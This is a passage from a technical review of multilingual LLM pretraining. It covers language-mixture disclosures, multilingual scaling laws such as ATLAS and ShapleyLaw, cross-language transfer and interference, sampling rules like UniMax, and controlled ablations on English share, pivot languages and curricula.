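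OpenEuroLLM released the data for Prelude's main training phase at launch and promised the data for the final phase later. Its announcement left out the language shares, but readers can work them out from the released files. The EuroLLM team published the multilingual web text used to train its 22-billion-parameter model. It built this dataset on the one for its 9B model, sorted the text more strictly into three quality tiers, and kept the best tier for the end of training.

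Although TildeOpen's developers released only the model's weights and not its training data, they published a table of token counts for each of its 34 languages, before and after repetition. The table gives more information about language balance than everything Google and Alibaba have released about Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

### From a choice to its effect

Developers' disclosures may not show which training choices improved a model. For Gemma 3, Google added multilingual text, rebalanced the languages with UniMax-like sampling, adopted a tokenizer that it calls more balanced for non-English languages, and included multilingual ability among the goals of reinforcement learning. Google credits its focus on multilinguality for the improvement over Gemma 2, but the controlled tests in the Gemma 3 report cover matters such as attention layers, long inputs and the size of the teacher model. Most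 of the gain could have come from any one of the four changes, so a developer who copied only the sampling might see very little of it.

Some teams publish the small tests behind their choices, which are better evidence than the recipe alone. To choose the mixture for EuroLLM's second phase, Martins and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three versions, using 80 billion tokens each. The versions cut English to 48%, to 40% (mainly to add code and mathematics), or to 32.5% (to add other languages). The last did best on translated versions of MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), but slightly worse on school science questions.

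These scores are averages over 11 languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, Hungarian, Romanian and Danish. The test did not include Maltese, Irish, Latvian or Estonian. It therefore gives some support for cutting English to help mid-sized European languages, but no evidence on whether this helps or harms the languages with the least text, which had the most to gain or lose.

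To choose among English datasets, the Apertus team continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens on several candidate mixtures. Three of these were 70% existing mixture and 30% new English dataset. This would have lowered the share of non-English text from about 41% to 29%, yet the average score on multilingual tests did not fall. It was 44.3% with the old mixture and between 44.5% and 44.6% with the new ones. Differences that small may be noise, and 100 billion tokens may be too few for any damage to appear. The better English text may also have helped the other languages through transfer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a higher non-English share always improves results outside English.

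EuroLLM's second release allows another narrow comparison, between two versions of the same model. Along with the 22-billion-parameter model, the team reissued the 9B model with the new post-training data and support for longer inputs. The two 9B versions share nearly all of their pretraining, whereas the 9B and 22B models differ in size, data filtering and English sources.

Developers of the models that do best on multilingual tests often disclose the least about their training data. In the Cohere team's comparison of small models, Qwen3.5-4B had the highest average on three multiple-choice tests and on school mathematics, but Alibaba has not said what share of its training text was in each language. The amount of training text might be enough to explain the result, even without a better mixture of languages. Qwen3, the previous generation, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If only 5% of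 them were in languages other than English and Chinese, that would be 1.8 trillion, about as many as EuroLLM-9B was trained on in all of its languages other than English.

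## Scaling laws and the cost of adding languages

Most researchers cannot afford to train dozens of full-sized models to find out whether a language's share of the training data or its total amount of text matters more. Instead, they train many smaller models and fit a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and, in multilingual work, the mixture of languages.

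### The basic formula

Most scaling laws start from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, which others call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the validation loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never perfectly predictable. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks as the model grows, and the data term, B/D^β, shrinks as the training text grows. Fitting the law means choosing E, A, B, α and β so that the formula matches the measured losses.

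Longpre and colleagues fitted their law, ATLAS, to models trained on MADLAD-400, a corpus of Common Crawl text in more than 400 languages. About 280 of their 774 runs used one language, 240 used two and 120 used larger mixtures. The rest continued the training of an existing multilingual model. For models trained only on English, their fit was:

L = 0.67 + e^6.18/N^0.41 + e^8.25/D^0.41

With 2 billion parameters and 42 billion tokens, this gives roughly 0.67 + 0.07 + 0.17 = 0.91. Doubling the text would cut the data term from 0.17 to 0.13, while doubling the parameters would cut the size term only from 0.07 to 0.06. A developer with this model should therefore use the next bit of compute to train on more text.

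### Counting text in other languages

The Chinchilla law has no place for a mixture of languages. ATLAS keeps the formula but replaces D with "effective data", which counts text in other languages at a discount:

D_eff = S(D_target) + Σ τ_i · S(D_i) + τ_other · S(D_other)

D_target is the text in the language being tested, each D_i is the text in one of up to three "transfer languages", and D_other is everything else. The weights τ express how much a token in another language is worth relative to one in the target language. Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of Catalan, 20 billion of Spanish and 70 billion in other languages. If a Spanish token counted as 0.2 of a Catalan one and any other token as 0.02, the effective data for Catalan would be 10 + 4 + 1.4 = 15.4 billion tokens.

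The name "transfer languages" is slightly misleading, because Longpre and colleagues got the best fit by choosing the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in their training mixtures, rather than the three they expected to help most.

The function S discounts repeated text. If a language has U unique tokens, then S(D) = D as long as D is no larger than U. Beyond that:

S(D) = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

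The parameter λ sets how quickly repetition loses value. If λ were 0.5, two passes through the text would count as 1.8 copies, five passes as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.0, which is the limit. Repeating every Maltese document a hundred times to match Prelude's average per language would gain a developer little over repeating it five times.

### How well the laws predict

The main earlier law for multilingual models comes from He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages in five groups. Their formula for group i is:

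L_i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) · p_i^(−γ_i)

D is now the total number of tokens in all languages, and p_i is the group's share of them. The formula assumes that a group's loss doesn't depend on which other groups make up the rest of the data. To test this, He and colleagues held the Romance languages at 20% or 50% of the data and varied the split between Germanic and Slavic, and the Romance loss hardly changed.

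Longpre and colleagues compared the laws on runs that they had left out of the fitting. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The figures are averages over eight languages:

| Law | R² on unseen mixtures | R² on the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.61 | −0.99 |
| He and colleagues | 0.70 | −0.65 |
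| ATLAS, target language only | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| ATLAS, target plus all other text | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| ATLAS, full version | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Counting the other languages' text was enough to make the predictions work for large models, but predicting results for new mixtures also required giving three of those languages their own weights.

The two multilingual laws also differ on whether a language's share of the training data matters more than its amount. Suppose a developer keeps the Slavic text fixed and doubles the total by adding text from other groups. Slavic's share halves, and with the γ of 0.094 that He and colleagues fitted for Slavic, its loss rises by about 7%, before counting any benefit from the larger total. In ATLAS, the Slavic text keeps its full value, and the added text helps or hurts slightly, depending on its weight. The better fit of ATLAS is some evidence that amount matters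 more, which would mean that Prelude's low non-English share hurt it less than the percentages suggest. However, this evidence comes from the ATLAS developers' own comparison, and most of the runs behind it used models smaller than Prelude.

### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer between two languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and another on an even mixture of the target and a source language. They then compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss in the target language:

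transfer score = (2 · d_mono − d_bi) / d_mono

The monolingual model's token count, d_mono, was 42 billion. If the bilingual model reaches the same loss after d_bi = 70 billion tokens, the score is (84 − 70)/42 = +0.33. Half of the 70 billion tokens are in the target language, so the 35 billion source tokens replace 7 billion target tokens, and each source token is worth a fifth of a target token. A score of zero means the source text had no effect, and a negative score means it made learning the target language harder.

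The average score was −0.23 for language pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so even a bilingual model whose languages share a script typically needed about 94 billion tokens instead of 84 billion. These scores come from models with 2 billion parameters. In larger models, languages interfered with each other less, and those that helped each other did so slightly more.

Sharing a script was the best predictor of a good transfer score, followed by sharing a language family. English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. As a linguist would expect, Norwegian gained most from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew. Transfer often ran in only one direction, and across all pairs the correlation between the score from A to B and the score from B to A was −0.11. Spanish and French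 helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not.

Most of the 1,444 scores in the full matrix are estimates, so a developer should be careful about using them to choose languages. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly according to their main text, or 90 according to their appendix. To estimate the others, they further trained a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how the loss changed in each of the other languages. They fitted a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the measured scores from these changes. Its R² in cross-validation was 0.85.

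The measured pairs cover only ten languages: English, Russian, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hindi. A random forest cannot predict a score outside the range it was fitted on, and the cross-validation did not test it on languages with little text. The finding that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language is therefore an extrapolation, as are most of the scores that matter for low-resource languages.

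In *Interference Matrix* (2025), Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues trained models on all 3,403 pairs of 83 languages, including many with little text. To make this feasible, they used tiny two-layer networks that fill in missing words. Adding a second language increased the loss in every case but one, Bosnian with Croatian. Script again predicted interference, but language family did not. Low-resource languages were hurt more by mixing and also hurt their partners more, which Alastruey and colleagues attribute to noisier text. If they are right, cleaning the text should help. *ÜberWeb* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that curating each language separately reduces interference.

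Some of the effect this study measured may not be interference. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a bilingual model presumably got about half as much training in each language as a monolingual one. Longpre and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing the bilingual model twice as many tokens before counting any harm.

The choice of partner language also mattered less as the number of languages grew. Alastruey and colleagues trained larger models and tested how well they recognised what a user wants from a short request. A Greek-only model got 45.8% right. Adding one language marked harmless in the matrix reduced this to 42.7% on average, and adding one marked harmful reduced it to 40.2%. With four added languages, the scores were 36.4% for a group marked harmless and 36.2% for a group marked harmful.

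Longpre and colleagues suggest that script matters because languages with the same script can share pieces of words in the vocabulary. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studies models that read text as images and have no vocabulary. In these models, adding languages in a familiar script hurt the original languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts. This fits the vocabulary explanation, although the comparison covers only a few languages.

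### The price of more languages

To estimate what it costs to add languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, always with equal amounts of each. They then put the number of languages, K, into the formula:

L = L_∞ + A · K^φ/N^α + B · K^ψ/D^β

L_∞ corresponds to E, and D is the number of tokens in the language being tested. The fitted φ was 0.11, so extra languages use up some of the model's capacity. The fitted ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model is trained on more languages.

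Suppose a developer wants to go from K languages to r times as many without increasing the loss in any of them. The size term stays the same if

A · (rK)^φ/N'^α = A · K^φ/N^α, which gives N'/N = r^(φ/α).

Similarly, the data term stays the same if the tokens per language change by a factor of r^(ψ/β). Total tokens are the number of languages times the tokens per language, so they grow by a factor of r^(1 + ψ/β). Compute is proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it grows by a factor of r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β). Other combinations, such as a much bigger model with less text, would also preserve the loss, but this one uses the least compute if the original model used the least compute for its loss.

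The multipliers that Longpre and colleagues published imply that φ/α is about 0.24 and ψ/β about −0.27. The last row below applies these exponents to a tenfold increase:

| Languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 17% fewer | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 32% fewer | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times | 47% fewer | 9.3 times |

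Expanding a model from 10 to 40 languages would mean increasing its parameters from 2 billion to 2.8 billion and reducing the tokens for each language from 50 billion to 34 billion.

Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times as much compute as training one of them. By this law, a single combined model would take only about 4% less compute than the four together. Its main advantage is that developers and users store and maintain one model instead of four.

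The calculation assumes that every language supplies the same number of tokens and leaves out the discount for repeated text. MADLAD-400 has only 770 million tokens of Swahili, so reaching 34 billion would take about 44 passes through the same text, most of which would add almost nothing. The 32% saving per language is therefore realistic only for languages with plenty of text.

Earlier results suggested that adding languages hurts performance much more. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models covering 252 languages. They expressed each result as the amount of monolingual text that would have produced the same loss. For a language with 1 million tokens, adding text from ten similar languages was equivalent to having up to 33% more text in that language, and adding text from ten dissimilar languages up to 22% more. For languages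 with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages had the same effect as removing 63% of the original text in their largest models and 88% in their smallest.

The largest of those models had only 45 million parameters, so they probably ran out of capacity long before a modern model would. Chang and colleagues also found that similarity in grammar predicted the gains better than overlap in vocabulary, which is hard to reconcile with the importance of script in the later studies. They attributed the losses to limited capacity, and that explanation has held up better than their conclusion that training on very many languages may not be the best choice for any of them.

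A more recent law covers mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This adds capacity with little extra computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages, with up to 200 languages. As the total grew from 12 to 200 languages, they tracked the loss on 12 of them, with the amount of text in each of the 12 held equal. The loss rose by 0.080 in models without experts and by only 0.014 in models with 32. When they repeated the comparison at one model size with different random starting points, the experts removed between 66% and 84% of the increase.

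Dag and colleagues also examined a fourfold expansion, from 50 to 200 languages. With 32 experts, 1.92 times the compute restored the average loss of the original 50 languages, but 32 of the 50 still had higher loss than before. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times the compute.

Both figures are well below the 3.8 in ATLAS, partly because the team used temperature sampling, which gave most of the new languages small shares of the tokens. The original 50 could therefore keep all their text with only 1.75 times the compute. The comparison also covers only the original languages, whereas the ATLAS calculation requires the new ones to reach the same standard. A developer who wants good results in the 150 new languages should expect to need more than 2.32 times the compute.

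### Using a law to choose a mixture

Developers can also use a law that predicts the loss for any mixture to search for the best one, but the answer depends on how they add up the losses. He et al. first minimised the plain sum over their five groups. This gave the group they call Indic 12% of the tokens, because its loss was small and improving it barely changed the sum. They then divided each group's loss by the loss a model trained only on that group would achieve, and Indic's share rose to 30%. In the 85-million-parameter models, the second mixture beat an even split by only 0.3%.

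Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found that language families can affect one another. They trained one model on 50% Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and another with the Spanish and Japanese shares swapped. Chinese loss was clearly lower in the model with more Japanese, which shares many written words with Chinese. The law of He and colleagues predicts the same Chinese loss for both models, because it assumes that families don't affect one another and the three languages belong to different families.

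Their own law measures transfer with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. A language's credit is the average reduction in loss from adding it to every possible subset of the other languages. With ten languages, an exact calculation would require 1,023 models, so Cao and colleagues approximated it from a single training run. They compared mixtures in two ways: the summed loss over ten languages, and the average accuracy over five languages on the common-sense test HellaSwag. They trained separate models for each comparison and recalculated the mixtures, so a row does not describe one model:

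| Source of the mixture | Summed loss (lower is better) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 24.44 | 34.3% |
| Shares in Common Crawl | 25.49 | 35.4% |
| Shares in the FineWeb corpora | 27.13 | 35.5% |
| He and colleagues | 24.75 | 34.6% |
| ATLAS | 25.35 | 33.8% |
| ShapleyLaw | 24.11 | 35.6% |

The mixture chosen using ATLAS did worse than an even split on both measures. In the ten-language comparison, it gave English only 1.5% of the tokens and Japanese 28%. A rival team fitted ATLAS for this test, on models of 243 million parameters, so the result may not reflect how well the law works when its developers fit it. Still, the test shows that a law that predicts losses well can lead to a poor mixture.

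Summed loss and average accuracy ranked the mixtures differently. The FineWeb mixture, which was mostly English, had by far the worst summed loss and nearly the best accuracy. ShapleyLaw recommended 26% English to minimise loss and 96% English to maximise accuracy. However, the models scored only about ten points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the gaps between mixtures were small. The average may also hide a poor result in Croatian, the smallest of the five languages. Within any one language, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with an average R² of 0.93. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model has improved in Croatian, but a poor guide to how much worse its French should be allowed to get in exchange.

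All of these laws also come from models much smaller than the largest in use. The biggest models in ATLAS had 8 billion parameters, whereas Trinity Large, which was trained partly on the ÜberWeb corpus, has 400 billion and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Dag and colleagues tested how well laws extrapolate by training one model well beyond the range they had fitted, with 21 billion parameters, of which it used 1.15 billion for each token. Their law's typical error rose from 0.03 to 0.17. Without the law's discount for repeated text, the error was 0.32, and ATLAS, refitted to the same runs, had an error of 0.23. All three errors on the larger model exceed the 0.080 penalty that Dag and colleagues had measured for going from 12 languages to 200.

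The penalty for adding languages probably shrinks as models get larger. Longpre and colleagues found less interference in larger models, and *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) describes the curse as mainly a problem for small models. The 3-billion-parameter runs of Foroutan and colleagues also suggest this.

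## Controlled experiments on language balance

A scaling law can recommend a language balance, but the recommendation is reliable only if the law's formula is accurate. Ablations that vary only the balance test its effect more directly, and most use versions of three sampling rules.

### The sampling rules

Let n_l be the amount of text available in language l. Under the natural distribution, the language's share of the training tokens equals its share of the text:

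p_l = n_l / Σ n_k

Temperature sampling raises each share to a power below one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_l = p_l^(1/τ) / Σ p_k^(1/τ)

At a temperature of τ = 1, the languages keep their natural shares, and as τ grows the shares approach equality. Several multilingual models from around 2020 used τ = 3.33, and researchers still use values close to it. Some papers report the exponent 1/τ instead, so the 0.3 that Dag and colleagues used in their mixture-of-experts study is equivalent to τ ≈ 3.33.

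Temperature sampling ignores how much text a language can supply. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculated in *UniMax* that a trillion-token run at τ = 3.33 would go through the text of the smallest languages in their corpus more than 100 times. Their rule, also called UniMax, limits the number of passes. It starts with the language that has the least text and works upwards, at each step dividing the remaining token budget equally among the languages that don't yet have an allocation. Each language gets its equal share or as many tokens as the limit allows, whichever is smaller, and any unused tokens stay in the budget for the larger languages.

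Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 billion tokens and four languages with very different amounts of text. All figures are in billions of tokens:

| Language | Unique text | Natural | Temperature 3.3 | UniMax, two passes | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 91.7 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 7.3 | 25.3 | 44.5 | 25 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 10 | 25 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 1 | 25 |

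UniMax starts with an equal share of 25 billion tokens per language, but two passes through D supply only 1 billion. Splitting the remaining 99 billion equally would give the other three languages 33 billion each, but C can supply only 10 billion. A and B each get half of the remaining 89 billion, or 44.5 billion.

Temperature sampling makes 13 passes through D's text, and equal shares would require 50. Under the ATLAS discount for repeated text, with λ at 0.5, 13 passes are worth about 3 times as much as one pass, and UniMax's two passes are worth 1.8 times as much. Temperature sampling uses 5.7 billion more tokens on D than UniMax does, and under this discount the extra tokens are worth about as much as 0.6 billion tokens of new text.

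Chung and colleagues tested the rules on an older type of model that learned to fill in gaps in text. At τ = 3.33, their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, clearly overfitted the Yoruba text, learning the repeated documents at the expense of predicting new ones. The smallest of the three sizes showed no obvious overfitting. The team then fine-tuned the models to answer questions in nine languages. UniMax had the best average score at every size while giving English only 1% of the training. The natural distribution gave English 47.7%, which improved the English score by only about 1%.

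UniMax had only a small advantage over temperature sampling. In longer runs with the smallest model, the scores were 81.2 for the natural distribution, 82.8 for temperature sampling and 83.1 for UniMax. Raising the limit from one pass to five or ten changed the score by up to 0.7 points, more than the 0.3-point gap between UniMax and temperature sampling. These results support flattening the natural distribution but give little evidence about which rule flattens it best.

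### Adding English

Foroutan and colleagues ran the broadest set of recent ablations on text-generating models, using models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, they varied the amount of English while sampling 29 other languages at a temperature of 3.3.

In the first of two setups, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, and the share of English ranged from 0% to 100%. More English meant less text in the other languages. The loss in those languages stayed roughly flat until English reached about 40%, and then it rose. At 40% English, Swahili had 0.67 billion tokens, down from 1.12 billion with no English. Losing that much text would normally raise the loss, so transfer from English probably made up for some of the missing text.

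In the second, every model received about 90 billion non-English tokens, and the researchers added 22 to 134 billion tokens of English. The non-English share fell from 80% to 40%, but the loss in those languages hardly changed. Results were similar at both model sizes.

This is direct evidence that the amount of text in a language matters more than the language's share of the training data, as ATLAS implies. The experiment did not show the penalty for a lower share that the law of He and colleagues predicts. It also suggests that a low non-English share, such as the 20% in Prelude 9B, may do little harm if the amount of text is large. But the experiment tested no mix with more than 60% English, and its longest run had about a fortieth of Prelude's tokens.

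Scores on question-answering tests did not fall in the other languages under either design, even where the loss had risen. The tests may be too hard to show a difference at this scale. In a later experiment, none of the 3-billion-parameter models scored above about 38% on the English version of Belebele, the reading test on which guessing gets 25%. In smaller languages, the scores would have had even less room to fall.

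### How the averages are weighted

The flat loss in the other languages is a weighted average, and Foroutan and colleagues do not define the weights. If they weighted each language by its training tokens, the average would mostly reflect the languages with the most tokens. With no English in the mixture, Russian, Spanish, German, French, Japanese, Italian, Portuguese and Vietnamese had 48% of the tokens. Haitian Creole, Burmese, Swahili, Telugu and Basque together had 5%.

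If the loss rose by 0.5 in each of those five small languages and stayed the same in all the others, a token-weighted average would rise by only 0.03, while an average that counted every language equally would rise by 0.09. The finding that English can make up 40% of the tokens without harm is therefore more reliable for German than for Haitian Creole.

The weight given to each language's loss can also decide which mixture scores best. When Cao and colleagues weighted ten languages equally, equal shares had a lower summed loss than Common Crawl's proportions, and a mixture with a temperature of 2 fell in between. Equal weighting favours equal shares partly because extra text helps a language more when it has little. Malay received 10 billion tokens under equal shares and about 0.1 billion under Common Crawl's proportions. A token-weighted average would have given Malay's improvement almost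 no weight.

A developer who cares about the worst-served languages should look at their scores separately, because the weighted loss can't show whether performance in those languages has changed.

### English or Russian as the pivot

If languages transfer best within a family, a developer who wants a model to be good at Ukrainian and Bulgarian should give Russian, not English, the largest share of the training data. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on English, Russian and 13 other languages, mostly Slavic or written in Cyrillic. In three sets of runs, they raised the share of English, Russian, or an equal mix of the two from 0% to 100%.

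English and Russian did equally well as pivots up to a share of 50%. Above that, the other languages had slightly lower loss with Russian. Using both gave the lowest loss, which the researchers attribute to English text being broader and Russian being closer to the other languages.

Their published token counts suggest a simpler explanation. When English was the pivot, Russian remained in the mixture as one of the ordinary languages, and English remained when Russian was the pivot. When both were pivots, neither took tokens from the ordinary languages' portion. At a nominal pivot share of 50%, the mixtures looked like this, in billions of tokens:

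| Pivot | English | Russian | The 13 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.0 | 11.1 | 38.9 |
| Russian | 15.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Both | 24.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |

With both pivots, the other languages had 23% more text than with English alone and 37% more than with Russian alone. The extra text could by itself explain their lower loss.

Based on the same counts, Russian seems to be a better pivot than the researchers concluded. The 13 languages had 10% less of their own text with Russian as the pivot than with English, yet their loss was no higher, and at large pivot shares it was lower. This agrees with ATLAS, which found that a shared script and language family predict transfer. English still worked well as a pivot for languages unlike it, so a developer covering many language families has good reason to use it.

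### From 25 to 400 languages

An experiment by Foroutan and colleagues did the most to weaken the idea of a curse of multilinguality. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on a fixed 40 billion tokens of English and divided another 60 billion tokens among the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 most common languages in FineWeb-2, using either the natural distribution or a temperature of 3.3.

English loss rose by about 1% at most. The average loss in the other languages stayed stable under the natural distribution and rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling.

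How much text did the added languages actually receive? The researchers published cumulative token counts for the 400-language mixtures, which imply these averages per language:

| Languages, by amount of text | Natural | Temperature 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 2.2 billion | 880 million |
| 26 to 50 | 170 million | 440 million |
| 51 to 100 | 15 million | 210 million |
| 101 to 200 | 0.9 million | 90 million |
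| 201 to 400 | about 0.05 million | 38 million |

The last figure for natural sampling is very approximate because the published counts are rounded. Even so, each of the last 200 languages received less text than a short novel, so the model can hardly have learned them. Under natural sampling, adding 375 languages reduced the original 25 languages' tokens by only 9%, so their stable performance is unsurprising. Under temperature sampling, their tokens fell by 63% and their loss rose.

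To separate the effect of sharing the model with more languages from the effect of having less text, the team also ran versions in which the existing languages kept their tokens when new ones joined. The loss again stayed stable under the natural distribution, and it rose less than before under temperature sampling, so part of the 0.1 increase came from having less text.

The researchers reported losses for the 25, 50, 100 and 200 most common languages, each group including the ones before it, but not for languages 201 to 400. Weighting the losses by token would also have hidden changes in languages 101 to 200, which had 0.15% of the tokens in the 200-language group under the natural distribution. The experiment shows that a developer can add small languages without harming large ones, but not that the small languages benefited.

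Among the models trained on 25 languages, the one that used the natural distribution averaged 50.1% on the English tests and the one that used temperature sampling averaged 43.2%, although their English losses were almost identical. The researchers suggest that the natural distribution helped English by including more German and French. But transfer from those languages should also have lowered the English loss, so something else may have caused the gap.

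### Balancing scarce text

Researchers building regional models have also tried balancing their data. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on South Africa's eleven official written languages. Their 3.8-billion-token corpus was 65% Afrikaans and 19% English. The nine Bantu languages made up the rest, ranging from 320 million tokens of isiZulu to 0.8 million of isiNdebele.

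The team also trained a version in which Afrikaans and English were limited to 25% each. They then fine-tuned both versions to sort news articles by topic and to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct:

| Task and language | Natural | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
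| News topics, isiXhosa | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| News topics, English | 63.5 | 55.4 |
| Names, isiXhosa | 48.4 | 39.2 |
| Names, isiZulu | 26.1 | 18.7 |
| Names, Setswana | 38.9 | 29.8 |

The balanced version did worse even in the languages it was supposed to help. On the other tests, including reading comprehension and mathematics, both versions mostly scored close to chance.

The size of the corpus may explain this result. The nine Bantu languages had 594 million tokens. If Lombard and colleagues reached the 25% limits by discarding text, the corpus shrank from 3.8 billion tokens to about 1.2 billion, and the Bantu languages gained nothing. If they kept the corpus at 3.8 billion, the model had to go through the Bantu text about three times as often, on top of the five passes they already used. They do not say which they did, but either way the balanced model was trained on no new isiXhosa text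 and much less Afrikaans and English. The experiment shows that removing text in large languages can harm performance in small ones, but it did not test the effect of adding isiXhosa text.

Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, avoided this problem by using English, Dutch and Chinese, which all have plenty of text. They worked within BabyLM, a research contest for training models on limited data. Each of their models had about 110 million parameters and made ten passes through 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They compared equal shares with mixtures in which one language had 50% to 90% of the tokens and the other two split the rest. These are some of the scores, averaged over a range of tests in each language:

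| English / Dutch / Chinese share | English | Dutch | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 47.1 | 46.6 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 46.6 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| 5 / 5 / 90 | 46.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

Nine of the 15 unequal mixtures had a higher average than equal shares, including all five in which Dutch was the largest language. The best was only 0.4 points ahead. The team trained each mixture once, so it can't tell how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The English scores suggest that they vary a good deal. English scored 48.3 with 20% of the tokens and 47.1 with 33%, but replacing English with Chinese is unlikely to have improved the model's English. The best of 15 mixtures will also tend to beat a single baseline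 by luck.

The safer reading is that moderate imbalance did no visible harm. Chinese, which had the lowest score under equal shares, scored slightly higher in the mixture that was half Dutch. Only the most uneven mixtures tended to do worse, though one of these, the 90% Dutch mixture, scored just above the baseline.

Hwang and colleagues point to earlier experiments that trained models on artificial copies of a language, so the copies did not differ in grammar or content. In those experiments, having one dominant language improved performance in the smaller one, especially in larger models. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) studies the same problem in real languages, using matched datasets so that differences in content are not mistaken for differences between languages.

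A mixture that works for one set of languages may not work for another. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) proposes a method for predicting a model's performance from each language's share of the training data, on the grounds that developers have to optimise all the shares together.

### The order of languages

Developers can also change when a model sees each language. A curriculum, in this context, is a schedule that introduces languages in stages, and some researchers have hoped that it would reduce interference. Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules for 3-billion-parameter models:

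| Schedule | First quarter | Second quarter | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | All languages | All languages | All languages |
| English first | English | All languages | All languages |
| Pivots first | English, Arabic, Chinese, Russian | All languages | All languages |
| Three stages | English | English, Arabic, Chinese, Russian | All languages |

The average loss in the remaining languages ended at about the same level under all four schedules. Each time a schedule added new languages, the loss in the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered. English ended with a lower loss under some schedules, but the researchers traced this to the larger number of English tokens in those runs.

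The small languages had about the same average loss under the three-stage schedule as without a curriculum. This is more encouraging than it first appears because, if the all-language mixture was the same in every run, the schedule gave them only half as many tokens. Early training on large languages may have prepared the model to learn the others faster. This is also uncertain because the weights are undefined, so the average may not reflect the loss on the smallest languages.

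The BabyLM experiments were cleaner because each language had the same number of tokens with and without a curriculum. The curriculum started with the dominant language alone, then used equal amounts of all three languages. Training on all the data at once did better in all 15 comparisons. When English had 80% of the tokens, the curriculum reduced the Dutch score from 46.6 to 40.8 and the Chinese score from 44.4 to 40.2.

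The two studies may disagree because their first stages differ in length. In that BabyLM run, the model saw only English for the first 70% of its tokens, whereas the schedules in the larger study introduced every language by the halfway point. When the dominant language had 50% of the tokens, the first stage took up 25% of training, and the curriculum's disadvantage shrank to 0.1 points for English and almost nothing for Chinese, but was still 1.6 points for Dutch. A short opening stage in one language is probably harmless, but a long one leaves too little time to learn the others. Neither study found that a curriculum improved the other languages, so it is unclear whether the order itself contributes to the results of staged recipes like TildeOpen's.

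Experiments that vary the order in which models see languages can easily change the amount of text in each language as well. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) describes 16 models that spent the first half of training on one language. In the second half, some models saw an equal mix of that language and a second one, and the others saw only the second. Second-language text therefore made up 25% of the training data for the mixed group and 50% for the others, so a difference between the groups could come from either the order or the amount.

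### How this fits with the curse of multilinguality

Longpre and colleagues found a clear penalty for adding languages, which seems to contradict the stable losses at 400 languages. Much of the difference comes from how each team divided the tokens and what it compared its models with.

Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the tokens and measured the penalty against a model trained on the same total number of tokens, all in the language being tested. With 25 billion tokens and 50 languages, each language would have 0.5 billion, while the single-language model would have 25 billion. In the ATLAS formula for English, the data term is 0.21 for 25 billion tokens and 1.04 for 0.5 billion. Transfer from the other 49 languages would make up some of that difference, but a large part of the measured penalty must come from having less text in the language.

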